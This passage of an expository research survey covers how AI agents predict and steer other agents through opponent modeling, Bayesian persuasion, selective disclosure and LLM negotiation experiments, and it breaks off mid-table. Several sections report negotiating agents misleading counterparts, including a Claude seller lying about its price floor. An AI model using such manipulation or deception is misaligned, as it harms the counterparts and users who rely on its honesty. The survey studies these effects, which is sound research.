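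For each target, the predictor received K complete earlier games, with K set to 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16. It then predicted whether the target would accept an offer, or what the target would offer next, in games it had not seen. Each decision was one row of a table. Some columns described the state of the game, such as the round, the current offer, and the last five offers and replies. Others summarized the round's messages. A sentence encoder turned the text into 384 numbers, which the researchers compressed to five.

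The remaining columns came from what the paper calls an Observer, a small language model with one to two billion parameters. Its prompt contains the public state of the game and the conversation, and stops just before the target's decision. The researchers keep the model's hidden state, the long list of numbers it computes internally while reading, and discard the "accept" or "reject" it could write next. The Observer is frozen, meaning the researchers don't train it on these games, and they never give it the target's earlier games.

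TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions from tables, then takes up to 3,000 rows from the 13 source models, together with the rows from the target's K games, and predicts the outcome for a new row. An extra column marks which agent made each decision, so TabPFN can detect, for instance, that the target rejects offers most agents would accept. Without this column, accuracy in bargaining at K = 16 fell by about five points.

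The measure of accuracy for accept-or-reject decisions was AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the probability that the predictor gave a higher score to a randomly chosen offer that the target accepted than to a randomly chosen one that it rejected. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a predictor that gave every accepted offer a 90% chance and every rejected one 80% would have a perfect AUC but would badly mislead a buyer about the risk of bidding low.

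| AUC for accept-or-reject decisions | Bargaining | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, K = 0 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Full method, K = 16 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Without the Observer, K = 16 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Direct prompting of a larger model, K = 16 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

In negotiation, the method ranked offers well even without having seen the target play, and seeing 16 of the target's games added only about four points. It relied mostly on knowledge of how agents in general respond to a price. The target's own games mattered much more in bargaining, perhaps partly because bargaining games averaged six rounds and negotiations 2.6, so the same number of games provided more decisions to learn from.

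For the comparison in the last row, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to make a prediction from the current game and the target's K earlier games. Gemini is far larger than the Observers and comes from the same family as the targets' models, yet at K = 16 it scored 6.1 points lower in bargaining and 6.7 in negotiation. It didn't have the 3,000 rows from other agents, which could explain part of the gap. It also ran with its thinking mode off. In a pilot with five targets per game, turning thinking on changed Gemini's AUC at K = 16 from 0.73 to 0.81 in bargaining and from 0.72 to 0.64 in negotiation. The full method scored 0.88 and 0.75 on the same targets. At K = 8 in bargaining, Gemini with thinking matched the full method. A reasoning model from late 2026 might do better than either, but this study did not include one.

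Discarding the Observer's answer lost little useful information. In bargaining, adding only its accept-or-reject probabilities to the game data raised AUC from 0.756 to 0.767, while adding its hidden state instead raised AUC to 0.793. The small model's hidden state evidently contains information about the decision that isn't in its answer.

Predictions of the target's next offer improved less consistently. In bargaining at K = 16, adding the hidden state reduced the typical error on a $10,000 split from $552 to $473, or 14%. An error of that size makes it possible, though not reliably, to distinguish a target that will demand $6,000 from one that will propose an even split. In negotiation, the hidden state did not clearly improve predictions, because the target's past offers already predicted the next one well. Direct prompting did badly at this task, and in bargaining its predictions were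 typically worse than always guessing the target's average offer.

### Deeds and promises

The messages added little to the predictions in these games. Once the predictor had the hidden state, removing the sentence encoder's columns left AUC in bargaining unchanged. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result with people as the targets, and also found a danger in relying on what a target says. The study used records of 42 students who played a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma against GPT-4o agents and could talk before each choice. Eight newer open-weight models predicted the students' decisions with an AUC of 0.80 from past decisions alone, 0.70 from dialogue alone and 0.79 from both.

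Seeing the current round's dialogue had little effect on the models' overall accuracy because two large changes canceled out. Accuracy rose from 76% to 95% in rounds where students did what they had said they would, and fell from 65% to 17% in rounds where students broke their word. The models were most credulous when a student announced a choice that he or she had not yet made in that game. They gave that choice a 69% chance on average, but students followed through 40% of the time. A target could exploit a predictor like this by promising to cooperate and then defecting.

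### How people and models track an opponent

A player of rock-paper-scissors can win consistently only by finding a pattern in the opponent's moves, which makes the game a useful test of opponent modeling. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, February 2026) compared four language models with 411 people from an earlier experiment. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 programs. Seven followed a fixed rule, such as copying the player's last move, 90% of the time. The other eight counted patterns in the player's moves and played to beat the move they predicted.

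Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did against the fixed rules, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. By the end of a game, people won at about the same rate as these models, except against two of the harder programs, whose next move depended on whether the program had just won, lost or tied. People did little better than chance against these two, while the three models won more often. Neither people nor models made progress against the most complex fixed rule. The open-weight GPT OSS 120B did worse than people overall, and its win rate fell as the record of past rounds grew longer.

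The adaptive programs were harder to beat. Against the two toughest, people and GPT OSS 120B won less often than a random player would, which means the programs were exploiting them. The other three models won slightly more often than a random player would.

Models from a year earlier were much less dependable. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) tested six of them, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, against two rule-based programs. One program repeated its move after a loss and switched to the move it had just beaten after a win. People finished an average of 6.4 wins ahead of this program, while the language models finished 6.4 behind. Against the other program, the models did better than people.

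Wang and colleagues also tried to explain the differences using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a short computer program to raise its score. Programs scored well if they predicted a player's next move accurately and were simple to understand. For each kind of player, the researchers picked the simplest program that predicted nearly as well as the best one.

All of the chosen programs count the opponent's moves, but in different amounts of detail. The program for people counts how often the opponent has played each of the three moves. The Gemini programs use a three-by-three table of how often each move came after each possible previous move. The GPT 5.1 program tracks the previous two moves instead of one, so its table has 27 entries. If an opponent cycles through the moves, the pattern soon shows up in the three-by-three table, but not in the three counts.

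People can beat a cycling opponent anyway, and their program accounts for this with a second component. It records how well each of the player's own moves has scored after each combination of moves in the previous round. A player can thus learn that scissors tends to win after a certain combination without predicting the opponent's move. Unlike the human program, the models' programs also calculate what the two unplayed moves would have scored. This might help explain why the stronger models learned faster, but the program for GPT OSS 120B has the same feature.

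Wang and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses about how the players decide, with moderate support from how well they predict. The program for Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the model's actual moves a typical probability of 0.49, compared with 0.33 for guessing. The similarity between models may matter more to a steering agent. The programs for the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 each predicted the other two models' play almost as well as that of their own model, even though the models come from two companies. The program for people predicted every language model worse than that model's own program did. A steering agent that had studied one frontier model would therefore have had a head start in predicting the others, at least in this game.

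### What past behavior leaves out

An agent's behavior reveals its policy only in situations that have come up. If the buyer in the first example had raised its bid every round, a conceder and a matcher would both have lowered their prices 90% of the time, and the buyer could not have told them apart however long it watched. The buyer has to hold its bid for a round to find out which one it faces.

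Testing how a target responds can do permanent damage. Albrecht and colleagues describe a target that cooperates as long as the other player does. After the other player defects, one type of this target has a 10% chance of defecting forever, and another has a 50% chance. An agent that always cooperates will predict the target perfectly but never learn which type it is. Suppose the agent considers the types equally likely and defects once as a test. If the target then defects forever, the agent can be 83% sure that it faced the less forgiving type, but it has lost the target's cooperation. An agent can weigh what it would learn from a test against such risks by simulating how the target might respond, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of rounds it looks ahead.

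The 91 student-built agents were not a hard test of this problem. The competition used ten versions of the bargaining game and eight of the negotiation game across four stages. Each agent belonged to only one stage, so it faced at most three versions of each game in an early stage, or five in the final. An agent's earlier games therefore often had the same rules and stakes as its test games, so the results give little evidence of how well the method would predict a supplier's agent's response to a very large order when it has handled only small ones.

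Targets also change. The students revised their agents between stages, and any owner can edit a prompt or switch to a newer model. Bayes' rule works badly here because if a type gives an observed action zero probability, the type's own probability drops to zero and stays there. Suppose the list contains "always A" and "always B", and the target switches between them at random. Once it has played both, neither type is possible and the formula divides zero by zero. Adding the probabilities each type gave to the observed actions, instead of multiplying them, solves this but creates a different error. If the target always plays A, and the list contains "always A" and "flip a coin", the agent's belief in "always A" settles at two thirds however long it watches. Some opponent models instead give recent actions more weight.

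A target may also treat different counterparts differently. The students in Zhang and colleagues' data cooperated in 71% of rounds with an agent prompted to be agreeable and 55% with one prompted to be extraverted. The eight models predicted 65% and 63%, a much smaller difference. A steering agent that learns from a target's dealings with others could likewise underestimate how differently the target will treat it.

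If the target notices that another agent is probing it, it can fake a weakness, as one of Li and Huang's poker opponents did. It can also model the other agent in return, as the adaptive rock-paper-scissors programs do. None of the programs that AlphaEvolve found, for people or for language models, allows for an opponent that does this. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* cites proofs by Nachbar and by Foster and Young that, in certain games, players cannot all predict each other correctly and also play their best responses to those predictions. Rock-paper-scissors suggests why, since once one player acts on a correct forecast, the other has a reason to move differently.

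Shapira and colleagues warn that others could use methods like theirs to extract an agent's concession patterns and exploit them. But they only forecast decisions in recorded games, where other players had already chosen the offers, and no agent used the forecasts to get a better deal. A buyer that did so would probably make lower offers than the recorded ones, and the forecasts are least reliable for offers that the target has never faced. The buyer would also need to know how likely a low offer is to fail, and a predictor with a good AUC can still misestimate that probability. In the rock-paper-scissors study, the language models did act on whatever they had learned about their opponents, and three of them won more often because they found patterns early. But no model played the same opponents without access to the history, so it is unclear how many of those wins came from modeling the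 opponent.

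## Steering by choosing what the target learns

A seller that can predict how a buyer's agent will respond to information can steer that agent by choosing what it learns, without lying or changing the price. Even an agent that reasons perfectly and knows the seller is trying to influence it may buy things it would otherwise have turned down.

### A test that passes some bad products

Suppose 30% of a seller's products are good and the rest are bad, and neither the seller nor the buyer's agent can tell them apart without a test. The agent gains $1 from a good product and loses $1 on a bad one, so it buys a product if it is at least 50% likely to be good. It therefore buys nothing without a test and only the good 30% with a perfect one.

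The seller can sell more with a worse test. Let the test pass every good product and a share x of the bad ones. After a pass, Bayes' rule gives

P(good | pass) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

At least half of the products that pass are good as long as x is no more than 3/7. At x = 3/7, exactly half are good, and the buyer takes every product that passes, or 60% of the total. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the same numbers for a prosecutor who chooses what kind of investigation to run. The judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent.

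| Test | Share of products sold | Buyer's average gain per product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $0 |
| Perfect | 30% | $0.30 |
| Passes 3/7 of bad products | 60% | $0 |

The buyer knows how the test works and correctly concludes that a passing product has an even chance of being good. But its gains on good products exactly cancel its losses on bad ones, so the test is worth nothing to the buyer.

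The only constraint Bayes' rule puts on the seller is that the buyer's beliefs after the test must average out to its starting belief. In the example, the buyer ends up at 50% for six products in ten and at 0% for the other four, which averages 30%. The seller's best result can be found by plotting its chance of a sale against the buyer's belief and stretching a string over the top of the graph. The chance of a sale is 0 for beliefs below 50% and 1 from there up, so the string rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from 0% to 50%. At the starting belief of 30%, the string's height is 0.6, which is the seller's best chance of a sale. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this construction (the "concave closure") works in general. If the buyer already believed that the product was probably good, it would buy anyway and the seller would gain nothing from a test.

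To design the best test, the seller needs to know how sure the buyer has to be. If the buyer requires a probability t above 0.3 that a product is good, the best test sells a share 0.3/t of the products, which is 60% for a threshold of one half. That same test sells nothing to a buyer that requires 0.6, because a pass only raises the buyer's belief to 0.5. A seller with no idea of the threshold could use the perfect test and be certain of selling 30%. Compared with the perfect test, the test designed for one half sells 30 percentage points more if the threshold is one half and 30 points less if it is higher.

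The buyer's owner can improve the buyer's outcome by committing first. If the seller can see that the buyer requires 90% certainty, the seller's best test passes only one in 21 bad products, and the buyer's average gain rises from zero to about $0.27.

### Binding the seller to its test

The imperfect test leads to a sale 60% of the time only if the seller can't tamper with the result. If the seller ran the test in private and told the buyer the outcome, it would want to announce a pass every time, so the buyer would ignore the announcement and buy nothing.

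Kamenica and Gentzkow describe several situations where this kind of commitment is realistic. US law requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favors the accused. Major medical journals accept a randomized trial only if the researchers registered its design before enrolling anyone. A software maker can offer a limited trial version, which lets the customer see the result directly. The seller may even keep the result to itself if the buyer knows which test the seller ran and that the seller can't fake a result. A buyer that hears nothing will then assume that the product failed.

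They also prove that no other way of communicating, with or without commitment, can gain the seller more than its best committed test. In the example, no one can sell more than 60% to a rational buyer by talking to it, so a seller that does better must be exploiting the buyer's mistake.

A buyer's agent can't read a seller's scaffold, so it can't see a price floor or a disclosure rule written there. Some researchers get around this by writing the rule into the target's prompt, in effect vouching for it. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), the persuading model instead explains its own disclosure rule during the conversation. But the explanation doesn't bind the persuader, so a cautious target would have to treat it like any other claim the persuader makes.

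### Two facts out of four

The seller in the example only has to know a threshold. The persuader in MindGames, a game that Moore and colleagues introduced in July 2025 to test planning theory of mind, has to work out what the target knows, what it wants and which facts would change its choice. Each game has three proposals, and each proposal affects three things. In a game about AI policy, these are safety, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, including four that the target doesn't know.

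In one game, the persuader wants proposal A and the target starts out preferring C. The target dislikes fast development and likes public trust. A proposal gains one point for each effect the target likes and loses one for each it dislikes. Suppose that, based on what the target already knows, C has one point and A and B have none.

| Facts disclosed | A | B | C | Target picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
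| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A slows development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A slows development, C speeds it up | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Those two, and B slows development and raises trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

In the second row A and C tie, and the target keeps its earlier preference. The persuader therefore fails if it only praises A.

Guessing rarely works. Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two are fatal and five make no difference. A persuader that discloses n facts at random, possibly repeating itself, succeeds with probability

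(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The part before the brackets is the chance of avoiding both fatal facts, and the part inside them is the chance of then including both necessary ones. The product peaks at n = 6, where it is about 0.22 × 0.34, or 7.5%. Moore and colleagues used a more generous chance baseline of 10%.

The target was a program that truthfully answered the persuader's questions about what it knew or valued, but gave no information unless asked. Only facts about the proposals could change its choice. The persuader could see the target's knowledge and values from the start in the revealed version of the game, but had to ask about them in the hidden version.

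When the experimenters revealed the target's mind, OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from September 2024, succeeded in 78% of its games, and human persuaders succeeded in 22%. When they hid it, humans succeeded in 29%, and o1-preview did not beat the 10% baseline. So o1-preview did much better when the experimenters gave it a model of the target, but it mostly failed to build one itself.

The main reason was that it didn't ask what the target knew and valued. Its first message disclosed an average of 2.3 facts, compared with 0.5 for people, and a persuader can't retract a fact once it is disclosed. People asked about everything the target knew and valued in about 40% of games, while none of the five language models did so in more than 23%. People's success rate also rose from 20% by the third message to 29% by the eighth, while the models did about as well with one message as with eight.

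Changing the prompt fixed much of this for o1-preview. Moore and colleagues tested variants of the hidden version in 20 games each. When the context included an example of a successful game, o1-preview succeeded in 60%. When it had to choose explicitly on each turn between asking a question and disclosing a fact, it succeeded in 80%, about as often as when it was shown the target's mental states. Models without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o, asked more questions under these prompts but won no more often. o1-preview seems to have been able to do the necessary planning but didn't do it unprompted. This gives a target's owner little protection, since whoever builds a steering agent can write the questions into its scaffold.

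### From a program to people

In a follow-up from February 2026, later revised, Moore and colleagues tested o3, OpenAI's reasoning model from April 2025, in three experiments. The first used the original study's program as the target again and compared o3 with the people from that study. In the second, people played the target, using values the researchers assigned, and could earn a bonus for choosing the best proposal. In the third, people judged the proposals by their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey.

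| Target | o3, mind revealed | o3, mind hidden | People, mind revealed | People, mind hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 65% | 6% | 22% | 29% |
| People with assigned values | 66% | 51% | 35% | 34% |
| People with their own values | 94% | 43% | 54% | 37% |

In the hidden version, o3 asked the program an average of 4.7 questions per game, while people asked 6.1. But o3 disclosed more than twice as many facts as people did, often too early. In one game it opened by praising proposal A for speeding up development and raising public trust. It didn't ask how the target felt about speed and trust until its fourth message, and the target disliked both. It then made up sizes for the effects, claiming that one was a "10-point swing", which the program ignored.

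o3 persuaded people much more easily. When people were assigned values and their minds were hidden from o3, it succeeded half the time while asking an average of only 0.4 questions per game. Its lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in the revealed versions of all three experiments, but could be due to chance in the hidden versions.

To test whether the facts persuaded these people, Moore and colleagues calculated what the program would have chosen after each conversation. When targets were assigned values and their minds were hidden from o3, it persuaded the real targets 51% of the time, but the same conversations would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. Something other than well-chosen facts evidently helped persuade people, at least by the program's strict standard.

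In the second experiment, the targets never made a worse choice than the program would have. They made the same choice in 61% of games, an equally good one in 20% and a better one in 19%, so they weren't simply gullible. The persuader succeeded partly because of how the targets handled ties. The program sticks with its first preference, whereas a person who sees two equally good proposals may choose the one the persuader wants. In some games, the persuader's favorite was also better for the target than its first choice. But in every game, a fully informed target would have preferred another proposal to the persuader's favorite, so the persuader's success could still leave the target worse off.

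Moore and colleagues' results support their conclusion that persuasion can succeed without planning theory of mind, but are weaker evidence that o3 lacks the ability altogether. Rhetoric can't explain o3's 65% success rate against the program, because the program doesn't respond to rhetoric. When o3 could see the target's values, it was good at finding the right facts. It struggled to learn those values in time, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that weak multi-step planning, limited working memory or a poor fit with an uncooperative partner could produce the same pattern.

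It is also unclear from the results how much modeling helps against people. Revealing the targets' own values raised o3's success rate from 43% to 94%, but these figures come from only 23 and 18 games. The researchers had excluded about three quarters of o3's completed games in that experiment because the target's first choice didn't match the values from the survey. With looser exclusion criteria, the difference is no longer statistically significant.

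### Arranging what others see

A newer test suggests that models have become better at planning what others will believe. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of beliefs to produce in simulated characters. The models could do this only by directing characters in and out of rooms and moving or altering objects, not by saying anything to persuade them. For example, a model can make a character wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen by letting her see it there, sending her out and then moving it. Each task also had a quiz version, in which the model read a story and answered questions about the same beliefs.

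The table covers the 440 tasks that involved at least one false belief. A model passed only if it answered every question correctly or produced every belief on the list.

| Model | Passed the quiz | Produced the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

Three of these models, all from 2025, were much better at tracking beliefs than at bringing them about. GPT-5, from August 2025, did equally well at both and was the only model to outperform the human participants. Its quiz results were also a poor predictor of which tasks it would fail. It produced the right beliefs in 74 tasks where it had failed the quiz, and failed to produce them in 62 where it had passed.

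However, the characters went wherever the model sent them and never acted on their own. The model also had information from the start about who had seen what. The test is therefore closer to the revealed version of MindGames, which o1-preview had already handled well, than to the hidden version. Models from late 2026 may well ask questions before they disclose information, but neither MindGames study included a model newer than o3.

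### Reading silence as bad news

The program in MindGames is easy to persuade in one respect, because it doesn't account for what the persuader leaves out. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman who produces a chart showing that one model has low lifetime costs. A sensible customer will ask why he chose that chart.

Economists have a strong argument, called unraveling, that this kind of skepticism defeats selective silence. It goes back to work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom around 1981. Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The seller knows the number and can prove it at no cost or say nothing, but can't lie. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would expect an average quality of 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would do better to prove it. The remaining silent sellers would average 2, so sellers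 with a 3 would disclose too. Silence would then mean a 1 or a 2, so sellers with a 2 would also disclose. Only sellers with a 1 have no reason to disclose, and buyers correctly take silence to mean the worst.

The same reasoning would protect the target in MindGames. If the target knew that the persuader wanted A and had all the facts, it could assume that the two missing facts about B were favorable. In the example above, it would then choose B, as it would with full information.

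More skepticism would not help the buyer in the product-testing example, who is already fully skeptical. That buyer lacks information because the test never produced it, not because the seller is hiding results. A seller that expects skeptical buyers therefore has a reason to avoid learning too much about its own products.

Unraveling can also fail because silence reveals little when proving quality is expensive or when the buyer can't be sure that the seller knows the facts. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) collects subtler explanations. The best sellers may stay silent to set themselves apart from mediocre ones that are eager to disclose. A seller with good news may stay silent because disclosing now would make it harder to explain silence later, when the news is bad. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) suggests that a seller may also stay silent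 because it doesn't know what its audience wants. If half of all buyers like a feature and half dislike it, a seller that can't tell them apart might reasonably not mention it. A seller that can model each buyer doesn't have this reason for silence, so its silence should make an alert buyer more suspicious.

### How skeptical are real targets?

Jin and colleagues removed all these complications in a laboratory game with secret numbers from 1 to 5. One player saw the number and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The other player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for a closer guess, and the first player earned more for a higher guess. People played 45 rounds and switched between the roles at random, so they knew both sides of the game. Unraveling still didn't happen. Players who saw a low number often said nothing, and guessers who were told nothing kept guessing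 too high.

Telling the guessers the true number after every round made them more skeptical, and so did showing them how often players had disclosed each number. Showing them the average of the disclosed numbers did not. A later version of the study, whose abstract appears in Consumer Law & Policy Blog's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is*, also asked players what they expected each other to do. Players who knew the number predicted the guesses accurately on average, and their decisions to withhold it closely followed those predictions.

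Language models may be too trusting as well. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had one model argue for a claim while another rated its own support for the claim on a seven-point scale. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, moved Llama 3.1 8B by an average of 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 over three rounds. It moved Mistral 7B by 1.48 points with a single message. A rational target's beliefs must, on average, end where they started, so a large average shift in one direction suggests that the targets didn't allow for the persuader's motives. But the persuader could use any argument, so these results don't isolate the effect of selecting true facts. The targets were also small, older models.

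Cheng and You then trained an even smaller persuader, Llama 3.2 3B, by rewarding it for shifting Llama 3.1 8B. Its average effect over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points. The improvement carried over to Mistral 7B, a target not used in training, where the effect rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 points.

Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2022), in *Persuasion Through Selective Disclosure*, analyze a seller that can learn a buyer's tastes before choosing which of a product's two attributes to show, with room for only one. A ski resort, for example, might show its family activities to parents and its parties to younger customers. Even a skeptical buyer can't infer everything from what is missing, because the seller has to leave something out.

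Suppose a product costs $10 and has two attributes, each worth between $0 and $10 to the buyer, with every value equally likely. A seller that knows nothing about the buyer shows one attribute at random, while a seller that knows the buyer's tastes shows the one the buyer will like more. A wary buyer realizes this and assumes that the other attribute is worth less than the one shown. An unwary buyer still thinks the choice was random, and so expects the other attribute to be worth $5.

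| Attribute shown | Buyer | Chance of a sale | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Knows it is random | 50% | $1.25 |
| The better one | Wary | 56% | $1.48 |
| The better one | Unwary | 75% | $1.25 |

Knowing the buyer's tastes raises the seller's chance of a sale by 25 percentage points if the buyer is unwary, but by only about 6 if it is wary. The wary buyer gains from being modeled, because it learns more from hearing about the product's better attribute than about a random one. The unwary buyer makes some purchases it regrets, but in this example its losses on them exactly equal its gains from good purchases it would otherwise have missed.

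At a price below $7.50, the seller would sell more to wary buyers if it could promise to choose an attribute at random. But once it knows the buyer's tastes, it will pick the better attribute, and a wary buyer expects this. These figures all assume a fixed price. Hoffmann and colleagues find that a seller without competitors can use the same knowledge to charge each buyer a different price, and the buyer may then lose what it gained from the better information.

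## Turning knowledge of the other side into concessions

A seller that knows what a buyer wants can charge for it. Suppose two agents are negotiating over a car, and the current offer is a sedan with a standard interior for $35,000. A luxury interior would be worth an extra $3,000 to the buyer and cost the seller $500.

| New offer | Change for the buyer | Change for the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Luxury interior, still $35,000 | +$3,000 | −$500 |
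| Luxury interior for $37,000 | +$1,000 | +$1,500 |

Both offers give the buyer something it wants, but only the second also benefits the seller. In the most direct experiment, knowing the buyer's tastes did not earn the seller more money. We would expect it to help, because a seller that doesn't know them might never suggest the interior, or might suggest it to a buyer that would rather have a discount.

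### Informing one side of a car negotiation

In May 2026, Cosentino and colleagues at Salesforce had pairs of agents negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, including the price, delivery date, trade-in value and warranty. All the agents ran on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025. The researchers gave each agent private weights for the terms, drawn at random for every negotiation. An agent's score for a deal was the weighted sum of its terms, rescaled so that 0 was the point where it should walk away and 1 was its ideal contract.

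An informed agent's prompt also listed the other side's preferences, sorted into critical, important and flexible. It instructed the agent to demand something in return for the things the other side needed and "never give them away for free". The researchers ran 100 negotiations under each of four conditions.

| Who had the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
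| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Giving the list to the seller alone raised the buyer's score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, but the seller's loss could be due to chance. These averages appear to leave out the failed negotiations, because the standard errors are too small to include so many zeros. If each failure counts as zero, the seller's average falls from 0.39 to 0.31 and the buyer's barely changes. A buyer that had the list gained only 0.016, about one standard error.

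DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, behaved much the same way. Informing only the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.070 and lowered the seller's by 0.016. The share of failed deals did not rise this time, so the increase with Qwen may have been due to chance.

The agents had read the list correctly. Another language model extracted their beliefs about the other side from their written reasoning. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important terms and got the direction right. By the middle of the negotiation, about 70% of informed buyers' beliefs were correct, though sellers' accuracy rose more slowly. This accuracy is unsurprising for agents with the answers in their prompts, but uninformed agents also beat chance, so they were learning something from the conversation.

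To see what agents did with these beliefs, the researchers compared each offer with the same agent's previous one and calculated two numbers:

concession = the sum of max(0, d × Δ) over the terms the agent had mentioned as mattering to the other side

own gain = the average of s × Δ over the agent's own most important terms

Here Δ is how far the offer moved on a term. The sign d is +1 or −1, depending on which way the agent believed the other side wanted the term to move, and s is +1 or −1, depending on which way the agent itself wanted it to move. A seller that gives away the luxury interior has a positive concession and no gain of its own. If it trades the interior for $2,000, both are positive.

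When agents made concessions, their own gain was usually near zero or negative, and it tended to be lowest for whichever agent had the list. But an agent that opens by asking for its ideal contract can only move away from it, so its own gain will be negative however well it bargains. The final contracts are better evidence of how well the agents bargained. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Yet the average price differed by less than $1,000 between deals where the seller conceded on the model or interior and deals where the buyer did. Price made up only 17% of what buyers cared about, so sellers had room to charge more.

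In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price was strongly related to the first price that either agent proposed and only weakly related to how much each side cared about price. Psychologists call this anchoring, where the first number mentioned pulls later ones toward it. The researchers did not assign opening prices at random, so something else may have driven both prices. But if the opening price does influence the final one, a steering agent might gain more by naming the first price than by studying the target.

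The researchers also tried to make agents bargain more like the seller in the $37,000 offer. Before each offer, an agent had to name a term to concede, a term to demand in return and a package combining the two. Among informed agents, this raised the share of failed deals from 13% to 20% and did not make the deals more efficient. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller answered by offering accessories if the trade-in went back to $5,000. Each proposal was a sensible trade, but the seller's reversed the concession the buyer had asked for. Because both agents used the template, the experiment does not show whether an agent could gain by using it against one that didn't.

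The prompts may have contributed to the sellers' generosity, since every agent was told that making a deal was important and that it should seriously consider any offer that seemed reasonable. The same model also negotiated for both sides, and nobody had trained it to bargain for profit.

### How knowing the other side's limit can backfire

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found an even stronger effect with newer models and a simpler problem. Two agents haggled over the price of a grocery item for up to six rounds. In each round, both named a price and sent a message at the same time, and if the bid was at least as high as the ask, they traded at the midpoint. For a kilogram of rice, the researchers drew the seller's limit at random between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00, so a deal was always possible. Agents knew the range of the other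 side's limit, and in some conditions also the exact figure.

The table shows how much of the available gain an agent got when it knew the other side's limit and when it didn't. The other side never knew the agent's limit. Each figure is an average over 80 negotiations, with failed ones counted as zero.

| Model on both sides | Seller, limit unknown | Seller, limit known | Buyer, limit unknown | Buyer, limit known |
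|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47% | 29% | 53% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 28% | 52% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51% | 33% | 49% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56% | 41% | 44% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60% | 42% | 40% | 35% |

All ten comparisons go in the opposite direction from what game theory predicts. It predicts that an agent with knowledge of the other side should capture most of the gain, for instance by making a final offer just inside the other side's limit.

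Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute the result to anchoring, in which the uninformed agent opens with an extreme price and the informed one concedes toward it. To see how this could happen, suppose the seller's limit for the rice is $1.65 and the buyer's is $2.55. A seller that knows the buyer's limit opens at $2.55, since the buyer won't pay more. The buyer doesn't know the seller's limit, so it opens at $1.20, the lowest the limit could be. If both then concede at the same pace, they meet at about $1.88, and the seller gets a quarter of the gain. A seller that knew only the range might open at $3.00, and they would meet at $2.10, which splits the gain equally. By the same arithmetic, two agents that both know both limits would also split the gain equally, and in that condition each side did get between 43% and 56%.

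An informed seller could avoid this loss by opening at $3.00 anyway. It could do even better by asking for a little less than $2.55 and not lowering the price, since a buyer that wants the rice gains nothing by refusing. The knowledge was valuable, but informed sellers did worse because the models tend to meet in the middle.

Informed agents also tried to mislead. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, rated their honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against their own interest). Their averages ranged from 1.01 to 1.26, where 1 meant misleading without technically lying. The informed agents still got the smaller share, even though uninformed agents were slightly too trusting, with averages of 2.25 to 2.69 on a scale where 2 meant evaluating claims critically.

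Bluffing may have worked better for agents that did not know the other side's limit. In one such negotiation, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller that could accept as little as $1.32 for a loaf of bread opened at $3.20 and later claimed it couldn't go below $2.30. It sold at $2.30 and took 74% of the gain. This is only one case, and the high opening price could explain the result just as well as the lie.

### Training agents for profit

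Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning. Its reward was its share of the gain, or zero if the negotiation failed. During training, the agent always knew the limit of its opponent, an untrained copy that did not know the agent's limit. Afterwards, the researchers tested the agent with and without knowledge of the other side's limit. The table shows how much its share changed compared with the untrained model in the same conditions, for one of the two learning algorithms they used. An increase of 0.10 is 10% of the available gain.

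| Trained agent | Tested knowing the other side's limit | Tested without knowing it |
|---|---|---|
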